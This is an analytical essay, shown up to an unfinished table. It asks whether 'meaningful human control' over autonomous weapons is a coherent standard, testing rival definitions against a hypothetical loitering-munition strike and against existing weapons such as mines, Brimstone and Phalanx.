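# Is "meaningful human control" over weapons a coherent and useful standard?

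## What "meaningful human control" asks for and why it is disputed

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard that would require people to play more than a nominal part in each use of force. It is aimed mainly at autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets from sensor data without further human action. The phrase dates from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the legal control of weapons. Campaigners, scholars and many governments have since adopted it, but no treaty defines it, and people still disagree about whether it has a definite meaning and whether it would do any good.

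Governments discuss the matter mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, 2026). A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons there since 2017. In November 2026 the parties gave it two more years and, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews (2026), left open whether the result will be binding.

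### From activation to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes in detail how these weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. The weapon checks these readings against a target profile, a generalised description of what it should hit, such as the radar signature of a type of warship or the shape and speed of a type of tank. If the readings fit the profile, the weapon strikes. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Landmines work this way, and so do some of the guns that ships carry to shoot down incoming missiles.

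A weapon does not meet the definition if only its other parts are autonomous. This excludes a drone that flies itself but waits for a pilot to choose the target, a missile that locks on to a target its user has already picked, and software that recommends targets to a commander.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target, an area and a period, but does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or what else will be nearby. The ICRC warns that if soldiers activate a weapon against utility trucks that the enemy has taken over for its troops, similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and course of a type of enemy submarine is safer, because a merchant ship is less likely to fit the profile.

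The user's ignorance therefore grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace at which the surroundings change. Armed forces have mostly kept it small. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the harm they did to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees the limits on other autonomous weapons loosening as militaries develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

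### The two premises

The reasoning behind the phrase is short. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva by a political scientist and the managing partner of Article 36, derived it from two premises, which one can restate as follows:

Premise 1: It is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.

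A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control.

Premise 1 is easy to accept and rules out very little. Somebody always builds the weapon, sets its parameters and switches it on, and a government can call that human control. British policy at the time shows how little the phrase "human control" commits anyone to. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the same ministry held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based solely on its own sensors, without recourse to a human, provided that the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 compared the two statements and concluded that the promise of "human control" needed a qualifying adjective.

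Premise 2 supplies it. If pressing a button can fail to count as control, we have to ask not only whether a human was present, but also what that human knew, how much time there was and what the human could still change. The organisation made these questions the whole content of the word "meaningful" in a later briefing on British policy (Article 36, 2015).

Both premises, though, only rule out two extremes, a weapon with nobody in charge and an operator who merely obeys a screen. They leave everything in between undecided. Critics call the phrase unfinished, and its own advocates have conceded this. Roff and Moyes described "meaningful" as mainly a signal that the concept needed further collective definition, and said the particulars had been left open to encourage conversation and agreement.

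The legal argument for human control is that commanders need it to obey the rules of war. There is also a moral argument. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes the control that matters as whatever type and degree preserves human agency and moral responsibility in decisions to use force. It argues that this requires a close connection between the user's intent and what the weapon does in a specific attack. A weapon can meet the legal requirement without meeting the moral one. For example, a machine that never hit a civilian might comply with the rules of war even though nobody had, in any serious sense, decided to kill the people it struck.

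### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the treaty and customary law that governs how armed forces fight, does not mention autonomous weapons, but its general rules apply to them. Most of the important rules concern "attacks", which the law defines as acts of violence against the adversary.

Distinction means fighters may attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and they may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. A tank is a military objective by its nature. A hotel is one only while it serves a military use, such as housing troops, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

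Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker must make this comparison beforehand, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and the law provides no common unit for measuring harm and advantage.

Precautions are the practical steps that make distinction and proportionality possible. Attackers must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. They are required to do only what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances.

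Legal review of a weapon comes long before any battle, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The British organisation is named after this article, which requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If software later changes how a weapon selects targets, the ICRC holds that the state must review it again.

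A rifleman can look at the target and hold fire, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements when activating it, before any strike. The ICRC concludes that this user must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it operates, and must allow for foreseeable changes. It thinks this is feasible only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and surroundings.

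Both sides can use the ICRC's argument. If existing law already requires human judgement about every possible strike, a separate standard of human control seems unnecessary. The ICRC, however, argues that a new treaty is needed because states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules.

Much also depends on how large a single attack can be. If a commander may count a week of strikes across a province as one attack, one judgement at the start might cover them all. Roff and Moyes feared that the term "attack" would be stretched in this way. They argued that complying with the law is not enough while the term can be read so broadly, and that requiring human control over individual attacks would keep its meaning from widening. This is the best reason in their paper for thinking that the phrase "meaningful human control" adds something, but it is incomplete. They also admit that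 nobody has defined an individual attack in practical terms, and the requirement can be no clearer than that definition.

### Charges and defences

Saying that nobody has defined "meaningful human control" is different from saying that it is meaningless or that it is useless, and evidence for one of these complaints is often not evidence for another.

A standard is incoherent if it has no consistent meaning, so that its supporters mean different things by it or it both permits and condemns the same weapon. It is vague if it has a consistent meaning but no clear boundary. "Tall" is vague but coherent, because people agree about the clear cases and disagree about those in between. A standard is useless if it doesn't affect what anyone does, or if it does harm, even if its wording is precise.

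Calling "meaningful human control" vague can easily hide incoherence in the idea. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), called "meaningful" an inherently subjective concept. It also reported that some people take control to mean an operator who makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target, while others think that sound design and reliable functioning can supply control without anyone deciding on each target. These people disagree about what control is, not just how much of it is enough. The paper found similar confusion about whether humans should control the weapon system, its critical functions (roughly, finding, selecting and attacking targets) or the individual attack.

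Opponents of the phrase bring five main charges.

- Vague: the phrase does not tell an engineer, a commander or a court how much control is enough.
- Redundant: humanitarian law already governs these weapons. A British minister gave this as the reason for rejecting a ban in 2013. ThePrint (2026), an Indian news site, attributed the same view to Russia and the United States, which oppose new binding rules. In September 2026 Turkey put on record, according to a United Nations transcript (2026), that references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond the existing ones.
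- Contradicted by legacy weapons: armed forces have long used weapons that act on their own after activation, often with little protest, and a strict reading of the standard would condemn them. The analyst Paul Scharre raised this in 2014, UNIDIR notes, against one set of minimum standards then under discussion in Geneva.
- Costly in lives: where a machine is faster or more accurate than its operator, a rule that keeps the operator involved may kill people whom the machine would have spared.
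- Doomed by competition: jamming can cut the link between operator and weapon, and machines can act faster than people can follow. An army that insists on human control may then lose to one that does not, and will drop the rule.

The legacy objection is essentially that the standard is incoherent, at least for anyone who endorses both it and the ship's gun. The objections about redundancy, lost lives and competition are that the standard is useless, because it changes nothing if it is redundant, does harm if it leads to more deaths, and fails when armies need it most if they abandon it under pressure.

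The five charges cannot all hold at full strength. A phrase too vague to exclude anything cannot rule out weapons already in service, which is why Scharre's objection targeted a specific list of requirements rather than the phrase alone. Likewise, a standard that only repeats existing law cannot lead to more deaths than existing law does. Critics who make every charge at once are criticizing several different standards under one name. Defenders, in turn, make the standard more open to the objections about legacy weapons, lives and competition with each requirement they add to make it less vague.

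Defenders of the phrase commonly make two arguments. The first is that it attracts agreement. UNIDIR reported that many states welcomed it in 2014 as a basis for discussion, and pointed out that people can discuss it without technical knowledge or predictions about the technology. The second is that an open standard gets a clearer meaning through use. Humanitarian law already relies on terms its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", and Article 36 argued that such law develops as people dispute its terms, act on them and react to what others have done. These arguments are in some tension, because if governments accept the phrase for its openness, some may withdraw their support as its meaning becomes clearer.

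### Where the charges can be tested

Abstract arguments will not settle much of this dispute, so it helps to test the charges and defences against eight cases. The simplest is an invented drone strike, judged by five definitions of human control. Its facts are fixed, so any disagreement about the verdict must come from the definitions, which makes the case a test of both vagueness and incoherence.

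Mines, homing missiles and close-in guns are the obvious examples for critics who argue that the standard would rule out weapons already in use. Supporters cannot dismiss these weapons as speculative, and they have to say which ones they would give up.

Since 2012, a US Department of Defense directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. "Appropriate" is no more definite than "meaningful", so the directive's record is evidence about whether a vague standard can guide the people who build and buy weapons.

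The proportionality rule is a test case for the defence that a standard gains its meaning through use. Like "meaningful", the rule's term "excessive" has no numerical definition, though soldiers, lawyers and courts have had decades to give it one.

Drafts of the Geneva negotiating text from 2024 to early 2026 use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They test whether constructive ambiguity, deliberately open wording that lets parties who disagree accept the same text, leads those parties to agree about weapons or only about the wording.

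An anti-radar drone, which searches an area for radar signals and attacks their source, is a useful test of the charge that meaningful human control adds nothing to existing law. Radars are military objectives by nature, so the rule of distinction causes less trouble than usual, and the hard questions are how long the drone may search, over what area, and how many strikes it may make. If existing law answers those questions without the standard, the charge is right in at least this case.

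The claim that human control leads to more deaths should be tested against real operations in which people and automated systems shared the work. Two air-defence disasters offer some evidence, because in each we can ask whether more human involvement would have prevented the deaths or helped to cause them.

In the war in Ukraine, jamming gives both armies a strong reason to use drones that need no operator after launch. How they respond to this competitive pressure matters for any standard that depends on restraint.

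## One drone strike judged by five definitions of human control

In this hypothetical strike, an operator launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The operator sets it to search 100 square kilometres for up to two hours for one type of enemy tank. Reconnaissance pictures taken an hour before launch show several of these tanks and no civilians near them. Engineers have tested the munition thoroughly, and the operator has trained with it. The operator can call off the search by radio at any time, but the munition sends back no pictures. After 70 minutes it finds a tank of the right type and destroys it, along with a civilian bus that parked beside the tank after the launch.

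Nothing malfunctioned. The munition's target profile described a tank and included nothing about buses, so a tank beside a bus matched it as well as a tank in an empty field.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) described the general worry about autonomy as a growing distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Here the operator made the decision 70 minutes before the strike, from another location, without knowing about the bus. Control depends on what people knew and what they could still change, not on whether the strike was lawful or whether anyone was on the bus.

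### Five verdicts

Roff and Moyes followed their two premises with four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. A person should act in time and be able to intervene in time. Somebody should be accountable to a certain standard.

The invented munition does well on most of Roff and Moyes's criteria. It is reliable, the operator understands it, and the operator is easy to identify as the person answerable for the launch. It does less well on context. Roff and Moyes want the user to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, but they set no maximum age, and the pictures were more than two hours old by the time of the strike. They also hold that a wider area and a longer search generally make outcomes harder to predict,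 which counts against this launch, but they don't say how much. It is also unclear whether the operator could intervene in time, because the abort command worked throughout but the operator had no reason to use it.

Roff and Moyes also want a human to make a legal judgement about every individual attack, and they would not let a weapon move from one attack to the next without a new order. One munition that strikes one tank seems to meet this requirement. If the operator had released ten munitions against ten tanks, the answer would depend on whether that was one attack or ten, which Roff and Moyes leave open. Their definition therefore gives no firm verdict on the strike. They conceded that it may be difficult to specify how much of each element is sufficient.

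Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* gives a much stricter definition. Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars concerned with military robots, wants the operator to be fully aware of the target area when starting a specific attack, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm, and be able to abort quickly. The hypothetical operator has only the abort command, so the strike does not meet this definition.

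Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. Fast, automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, invents explanations, tends to accept suggestions and ignores missing evidence. Someone reasoning this way may see people loading rakes onto a truck and conclude they are loading rifles. Slower, deliberate reasoning can correct such mistakes, but stress and time pressure easily disrupt it. Sharkey therefore thinks a button for approving or vetoing the machine's choice is not enough. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who worked by approving them were significantly less accurate. This is good evidence that human approval can be an ineffective check on the machine, but not that it always is. Sharkey also does not say how much deliberation time would be enough.

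*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, starts instead with weapons that armed forces already use. It gives the example of a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and lets a computer guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre hold that this pilot has meaningful human control. That is doubtful under Sharkey's conditions, since a few seconds leave little time for deliberation.

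They propose three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, proper design, testing and training make the operators' control effective.

The invented strike probably passes. The operator made a conscious decision to launch, understood the munition and had looked at recent pictures. The bus does not count against the operator, because this definition concerns what the operator knew when deciding. One could object that nobody can ensure lawfulness over 100 square kilometres for two hours from a few pictures. The ICRC maintains that the law presupposes context-specific human judgement, which people cannot delegate to a machine. If a busy road crossed the search area, the operator should have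 expected vehicles near the tanks, and the strike would fail even under Horowitz and Scharre's definition. In a shorter piece for Just Security, an online law forum, they called the three components "merely a starting point".

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an assessment should cover a weapon's whole life cycle, especially design, operational planning and the engagement itself, and not only the operator's actions. In the invented case, a designer wrote a profile that ignored nearby vehicles, a planner allowed the munition into an area that civilians could enter, and the operator launched it. The designer may have mattered most, since a check for other vehicles near the tank could have prevented the strike. But Trabucco gives no rule for combining these contributions, and she declines to claim that the stages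 together amount to meaningful human control, which she calls a moving target. Her account can help an investigator find where things went wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the strike was under meaningful human control.

Trabucco also disagrees with Roff and Moyes about whether the definition should include accountability. They include it, partly because people who expect to face consequences behave more carefully. She leaves it out because assigning responsibility after an attack has no effect on what the weapon does. The invented strike doesn't test this disagreement, because its operator is accountable.

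The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof takes a position close to the life-cycle view. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), she showed that control is spread across the targeting cycle rather than located at the trigger. In that cycle, armed forces choose and examine targets and assign weapons to them. Her account describes many ordinary strikes well. A pilot who bombs a building that planners have studied for days may know little about it, yet it would be odd to say that nobody controlled the attack.

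It works less well for the tank. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's similar "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They accept that this can work for targets that planners know about and can map in advance. They think it helps little with targets of opportunity, and is deeply problematic for weapons that loiter where civilians live, because the conditions that justified the launch may change during the search. The planners of the invented strike knew what type of tank they wanted to hit, but not which tank it would be or what would be standing next to it, so they could not make any judgement about the bus when they planned the attack.

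The newest definition comes from *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026), which proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, judges deliberately, and notices when bias, tiredness or missing information makes a good decision unlikely. Holland Michel objects that under existing proposals a user can have the means of control without any continuing duty to exercise it, as with a kill switch that nobody ever touches. The invented operator fits this description fairly closely. Holland Michel suggests that the weapon's interface might require the user to check through other sources that no civilians are near a potential target before approving an attack. The munition had no such step, so the strike probably fails this definition.

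That verdict is less certain than Sharkey's. The operator might have planned the launch with great care and then stared at the screen for 70 minutes. Holland Michel describes mindfulness as a measurable standard but does not say how to measure it. Attention alone would also not have revealed the bus.

| Definition | Main conditions | Verdict on the strike | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely action and intervention, accountability | Undecided | The pictures were over two hours old, and the definition has no maximum age |
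| Sharkey | Full awareness, ability to react to change, active participation, time to deliberate, means to abort | Not under control | The operator never saw or considered this target |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Conscious decision, enough information to ensure lawfulness, testing and training | Probably under control | The operator made an informed decision at launch |
| Trabucco | Human judgement in design, planning and engagement | None | There is no rule for adding up the stages |
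| Holland Michel | Attention, deliberate judgement, awareness of one's own limits | Probably not under control | Nobody had to check for civilians before the strike |

### Launch or strike

The verdicts differ mainly because the definitions concern different decisions. Horowitz and Scharre judge the launch, while Sharkey and Holland Michel judge the attack on the particular tank. Roff and Moyes accept a decision made at launch only if the information behind it stays relevant. Trabucco also considers decisions other people made months or years earlier.

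If the munition instead searched one square kilometre for five minutes, and the operator had just looked over the whole area, the strike would very likely pass Roff and Moyes's test, because the information would be fresh. It would pass Horowitz and Scharre's test more comfortably than before. It would still fail Sharkey's, because he rejects every weapon that selects and attacks its own targets.

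If the munition in the two-hour search instead sent live video and gave the operator 20 seconds to veto the strike, the operator might well spot the bus. That would largely remove Roff and Moyes's main difficulty, but Sharkey would still object because such a short veto window leaves no time for doubt. Holland Michel's verdict would depend on whether the operator really thought about the video.

Finally, suppose the munition shows the operator the tank and everything around it, and attacks only if the operator studies the scene for several minutes and then decides to strike. It would pass every definition that yields a verdict. A munition with no limit on time or area, launched by someone who doesn't know what it attacks, would fail them all.

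The five definitions therefore give the same answer in clear cases and different answers in those in between, as one would expect from a vague standard. But some of the disagreement is about the kind of control required, rather than how much. Good enough information at launch will satisfy Horowitz and Scharre, but no amount of it will satisfy Sharkey, who wants a person to consider the target itself.

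### What an engineer would still need to know

Even if a government settles this question by requiring a person to judge each strike, an engineer still needs to know how old the picture may be, how much of the surroundings it must show, how long the operator must have to look at it, how often the radio link may fail, and how often the munition may mistake something else for a tank. None of the five definitions gives a figure for any of these.

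A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General, which drew on submissions from states, comes closer to a specification. It lists six things that humans should retain, which Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, sets out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.

- **Sufficient information about the weapon and its context to ensure compliance with international law.** "Sufficient" has no threshold here, either for the age of the information or for its detail.
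- **The ability to exercise judgement to the extent that humanitarian law requires.** The threshold is whatever the law requires, so states that disagree about the law will disagree about this as well. Zamani adds that it is unclear whether the phrase covers only existing rules or also new ones for autonomous weapons.
- **The ability to limit the types of tasks and targets.** An engineer can build this and an inspector can check it, but nothing determines how narrow a type must be. "One model of tank" is a type, and so is "any vehicle".
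- **The ability to limit duration, area and scale of use.** There is no maximum. The invented operator chose two hours and 100 square kilometres, but two weeks and a whole province would also be limits.
- **The ability to redefine or modify the weapon's objectives or missions.** The list doesn't settle whether this must be possible after launch, or how quickly.
- **The ability to interrupt or deactivate the weapon.** This is the closest to something an engineer can test, because a weapon either has an abort command or lacks one. But the list has no latest moment at which the command must still work and no required reliability for the link. Links do fail. Zamani mentions Russia's Uran-9 combat robot, whose remote control frequently malfunctioned in Syria.

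So none of the six sets a numerical threshold, though one can check whether a weapon has the functions described in the last four. The invented munition already has a target setting, a limit on time and area, and an abort command. Even if its makers added a way to change its mission in flight, it could still destroy the tank and the bus.

Zamani objects that the list mixes legal goals with technical functions and ignores the differences between kinds of system. Operators may be unable to recall a munition, but it is relatively easy to establish who activated it. Software that plans operations in place of staff officers leaves a much larger gap between a human decision and its result. He concludes that meaningful human control works better as a framework for designing, reviewing and regulating weapons than as a test for use in battle. That would spare the soldier an impossible calculation,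 but it would not help the engineer much, and a reviewer deciding whether to approve the munition before purchase would still need to know how large a search area is too large.

### Control as a weighted score

Nayak and colleagues try to supply the missing numbers. Their preprint deals with autonomous cyber weapons, programs that choose targets and actions in computer networks without a person approving each one. They score control on five dimensions, each from 0 to 1, and add the scores up with weights:

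control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Understanding is how well the state has studied the weapon's behaviour before using it, and prediction is whether it can list the targets in advance. Override is 0 if nobody can abort the operation, 0.5 if the abort signal needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Time is how long people have after noticing an action before it becomes irreversible. Audit is whether an outside body can review a record of what the weapon did.

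Because the score is a sum, a high mark on one component can make up for a low mark on another. A weapon that nobody can stop once it starts would get zero for override, but with full marks on everything else it would still score 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.70. That is higher than any of the eleven real cyber operations in the preprint, of which the highest, the Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure known as Volt Typhoon, scores 0.66.

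The pass mark is

0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With R set at 15, the pass mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. The weapon that nobody can stop fails in both cases. But if π is 0.6 or lower, the pass mark falls to 0.70 or below, and the same weapon passes on its total.

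Nayak and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A weapon with full marks elsewhere and 0.60 for override scores 0.88 and clears the 0.875 mark, although by their own reasoning it should need an override score of about 0.93. They therefore require a separate check on each dimension. This fixes the test, but any weapon that passes every check also clears the total, so the sum is then useful only for ranking weapons.

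The scale was not meant for drones, but it can be applied to the invented strike. The munition would get full marks for override because the operator could abort at any time. The operator's inability to see what was happening would lower only the time score, which makes up a tenth of the total. The bus would not affect π, since π concerns the target and the target was a tank.

Choosing a threshold for control is much easier than giving other people a reason to accept it, and these numbers have little support. Nayak and colleagues call their weights and thresholds illustrative, report that they found no published survey of experts to base the weights on, and note that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. They also used three instances of a large language model to score the same cases from short descriptions. The three sets of scores were close to one another, but an imaginary, well-governed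 defensive system scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the researchers had given it 0.91. With a pass mark of 0.875, the system passes on the researchers' score and fails on all three of the model's. Agreement among instances of a language model is also weak evidence that human experts would agree.

### Graduated rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini make more progress without using numbers. They adapt Sharkey's scale of five levels of human involvement. At the top level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses one. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a person overrides it. At the bottom level, the program selects and attacks targets by itself, based on goals people set when planning or activating it.

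Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules that assign a level of human control to each use of a weapon, depending on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. One of the top two levels applies by default, but states could agree on exceptions. Human approval might be enough in a desert or on the high seas if a human confirms that no civilians are present, and a power of veto might be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm counts in favour of stricter control. They consider the bottom level incompatible with meaningful human control.

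The invented strike clearly fails, because the default rule covers munitions that loiter in search of targets of opportunity where civilians may appear, and a person should therefore have chosen the tank. An engineer can build a munition to that rule. Because the level of human judgement it requires varies with the use, the scheme also answers an American objection, quoted by Zamani, that no fixed level suits every context.

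This approach still leaves some vagueness. Somebody has to decide whether a desert with one road through it counts as a place without civilians. The levels also specify who selects the target but not how carefully, so an operator who clicks on a tank after two seconds is at the same level as one who studies it for ten minutes. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this with training, and with systems that present information people can understand and explain their suggestions. They admit that deep neural networks, the software behind much image recognition, mostly cannot do this. They also still have to say how much information is enough.

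The exceptions are also disputed. Sharkey calls approval and veto unacceptable forms of control, while Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing for the committee Sharkey chairs, would allow both in limited circumstances. How broad the exceptions should be depends partly on one's view of the automatic defences that ships and bases already rely on.

### Would another word help?

Some critics would rather change the term. Holland Michel reports that Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed "meaningful human deliberation", to make human reasoning a fixed requirement in any decision to use force. By contrast, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" implies close supervision, which an enemy can disrupt by cutting the link and which loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They would model the relationship between humans and weapons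 on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task.

If deliberation means thinking about each target, the hypothetical strike fails, because nobody thought about that tank and what was beside it. Under command it could pass, since a person set the type of target, the area and the time limit and delegated the rest. Each new term thus makes it clearer whether to judge the launch or the strike, but we would still need to settle how much deliberation is enough or how precise an order must be.

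A further problem with "command" is that machines don't fully meet the conditions that make it reasonable to let a human subordinate act alone. In a table of the principles of mission command, Hepworth and colleagues mark mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable. A soldier who came across the tank and the bus could work out that the commander would probably not want the shot, but the munition had only its profile to go by.

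### Incoherent or unfinished?

Zamani cites Article 36's 2013 paper as evidence that the phrase was confused from the start. The group first asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, then asked it not to develop weapons that could attack without such control. Zamani sees a shift from a requirement for using weapons to a test for prohibiting them. But the two requests are consistent, because if soldiers must keep control over attacks, it makes sense not to build weapons that make such control impossible.

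The definitions also agree more on the elements of control than their verdicts suggest. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and combined their common features into five elements: awareness, weaponeering (roughly, matching the weapon to the task), control of the context, prediction and accountability. Hepworth and colleagues, citing earlier reviews by Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund, list four features that existing definitions share: training and clear information, a means of intervening with enough time to use it, thorough testing, and accountability. Both lists resemble the one that Roff and Moyes drew up in 2016, and such similarity would be unlikely if the phrase had no common meaning.

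However, two people may both demand "awareness" when one means awareness at launch and the other means awareness of the target just before impact. They will then give opposite verdicts on the same strike, and specifying the area, time or reliability will not settle their disagreement. To this extent the charge of incoherence is correct, but it applies to the bare phrase "meaningful human control", not to each definition taken separately. Sharkey's conditions are consistent, and so are Horowitz and Scharre's. Article 36's longer wording, control "over individual attacks", only partly removes the ambiguity, because "attack" can mean either the whole search or the final dive.

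Most of the fault therefore lies in missing thresholds. One sentence in a treaty could end the incoherence by stating whether a person must judge only the launch or also each target. Setting thresholds would take much more work, and they would probably have to differ between a tank in a desert and a tank in a town. Defenders of an open standard expect thresholds to emerge from practice over time, as they believe has happened with "excessive" in the proportionality rule.

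## Mines, homing missiles and close-in guns already in service

Armed forces have used weapons that find their own targets for decades, which provides some evidence of how much human control people will accept. Critics of meaningful human control argue that this history creates a dilemma for the standard. If it requires someone to consider each target before the strike, as Sharkey's version does, it rules out the automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, which hardly anyone has asked navies to give up. If it is loose enough to allow every weapon in service, it must allow a mine that explodes under whatever drives over it twenty years after it was laid, and it is hard to see what the standard would then prohibit.

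Horowitz and Scharre objected to strict standards in Just Security. They noted that campaigners generally describe autonomous weapons as a future problem, and argued that a definition ruling out many weapons "used without controversy for decades" must therefore have missed what is new about autonomy. This argument assumes that campaigners object only to future weapons and that a lack of controversy shows the old ones to be under adequate control. Mines are a counterexample to both assumptions, because campaigners have fought them since the early 1990s. For the other weapons, we need to look at how they work.

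### What the person chooses and what the sensors determine

Older weapons differ in how much the user leaves to the sensors: the object, the time, the place or all three.

A soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine chooses the spot, the fuze and, on some models, how long the mine stays live. The simplest fuze is a plate that gives way under a load, usually of 100 kilograms or more, so a person on foot will not normally set it off. Other fuzes react when a passing hull tilts a rod, or to the magnetic field of a large mass of steel. A pressure plate responds the same way to a tank, a school bus and a tractor. The soldier decides exactly where the mine will explode, but not what will set it off or when, and usually nobody can stop the mine without going back to remove it.

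With the Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, the gunner chooses the specific vehicle to attack, and almost nothing is left to be determined after launch. The gunner finds a vehicle through a thermal sight, decides that it is a proper target, and adjusts a frame on the display to fit around it. The gunner fires only after the missile's infrared seeker has locked on to the image inside the frame. In flight, the seeker compares each new image with the last one to keep the missile heading towards the same object. The gunner can take cover immediately after firing but cannot recall the missile, so if a child runs up to the tank during the few seconds of flight, the missile will still hit the tank.

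An aircraft's crew can fire Brimstone, a British missile for attacking armoured vehicles, at vehicles they cannot see. They first set where the search should begin and end. The missile flies to that area and scans the ground with a short-wavelength radar. Its software compares the radar returns with the stored characteristics of armoured vehicles and steers the missile into an object that matches. If it finds no match in the area, the missile destroys itself. The crew therefore chooses the type of target and the search area, while the software determines which vehicle the missile hits.

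The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, retired in the 1990s, extended the same idea over a much larger area. A ship or submarine fired it at an enemy vessel that might be more than 400 kilometres away, based on a report of the vessel's position. The missile took about half an hour to travel that far. In that time, a warship moving at 30 knots could go about 28 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere within some 2,400 square kilometres. The missile therefore flew a search pattern, using its sensors to find a ship. The crew intended to hit a particular ship, but the missile could hit another one in its path. This danger to neutral shipping was a well-known drawback, and the navy never fired the missile in combat.

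The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre rapid-fire gun with its own two radars. The US Navy has carried it on ships since about 1980, and many other navies have bought it. In automatic mode, one radar searches the sky around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer checks whether the object's speed and course make it a threat. If so, the second radar tracks the object, the gun fires, and the computer compares the paths of the shells and the target to correct the aim. When the target is destroyed, the gun stops firing and the system goes back to searching. The crew decides when to switch on automatic mode, can block off directions in which the gun must not fire, and can make it hold fire.

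They have little time to do so, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last two kilometres to the ship in under seven seconds. The computer also selects targets by speed and course, without checking whether an object is friendly. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Gulf, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the battleship without killing anyone.

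| Weapon | Target type | Area | Duration | Chance to abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Any vehicle that triggers the fuze | One spot | Years or decades, unless it has a timer | Usually none |
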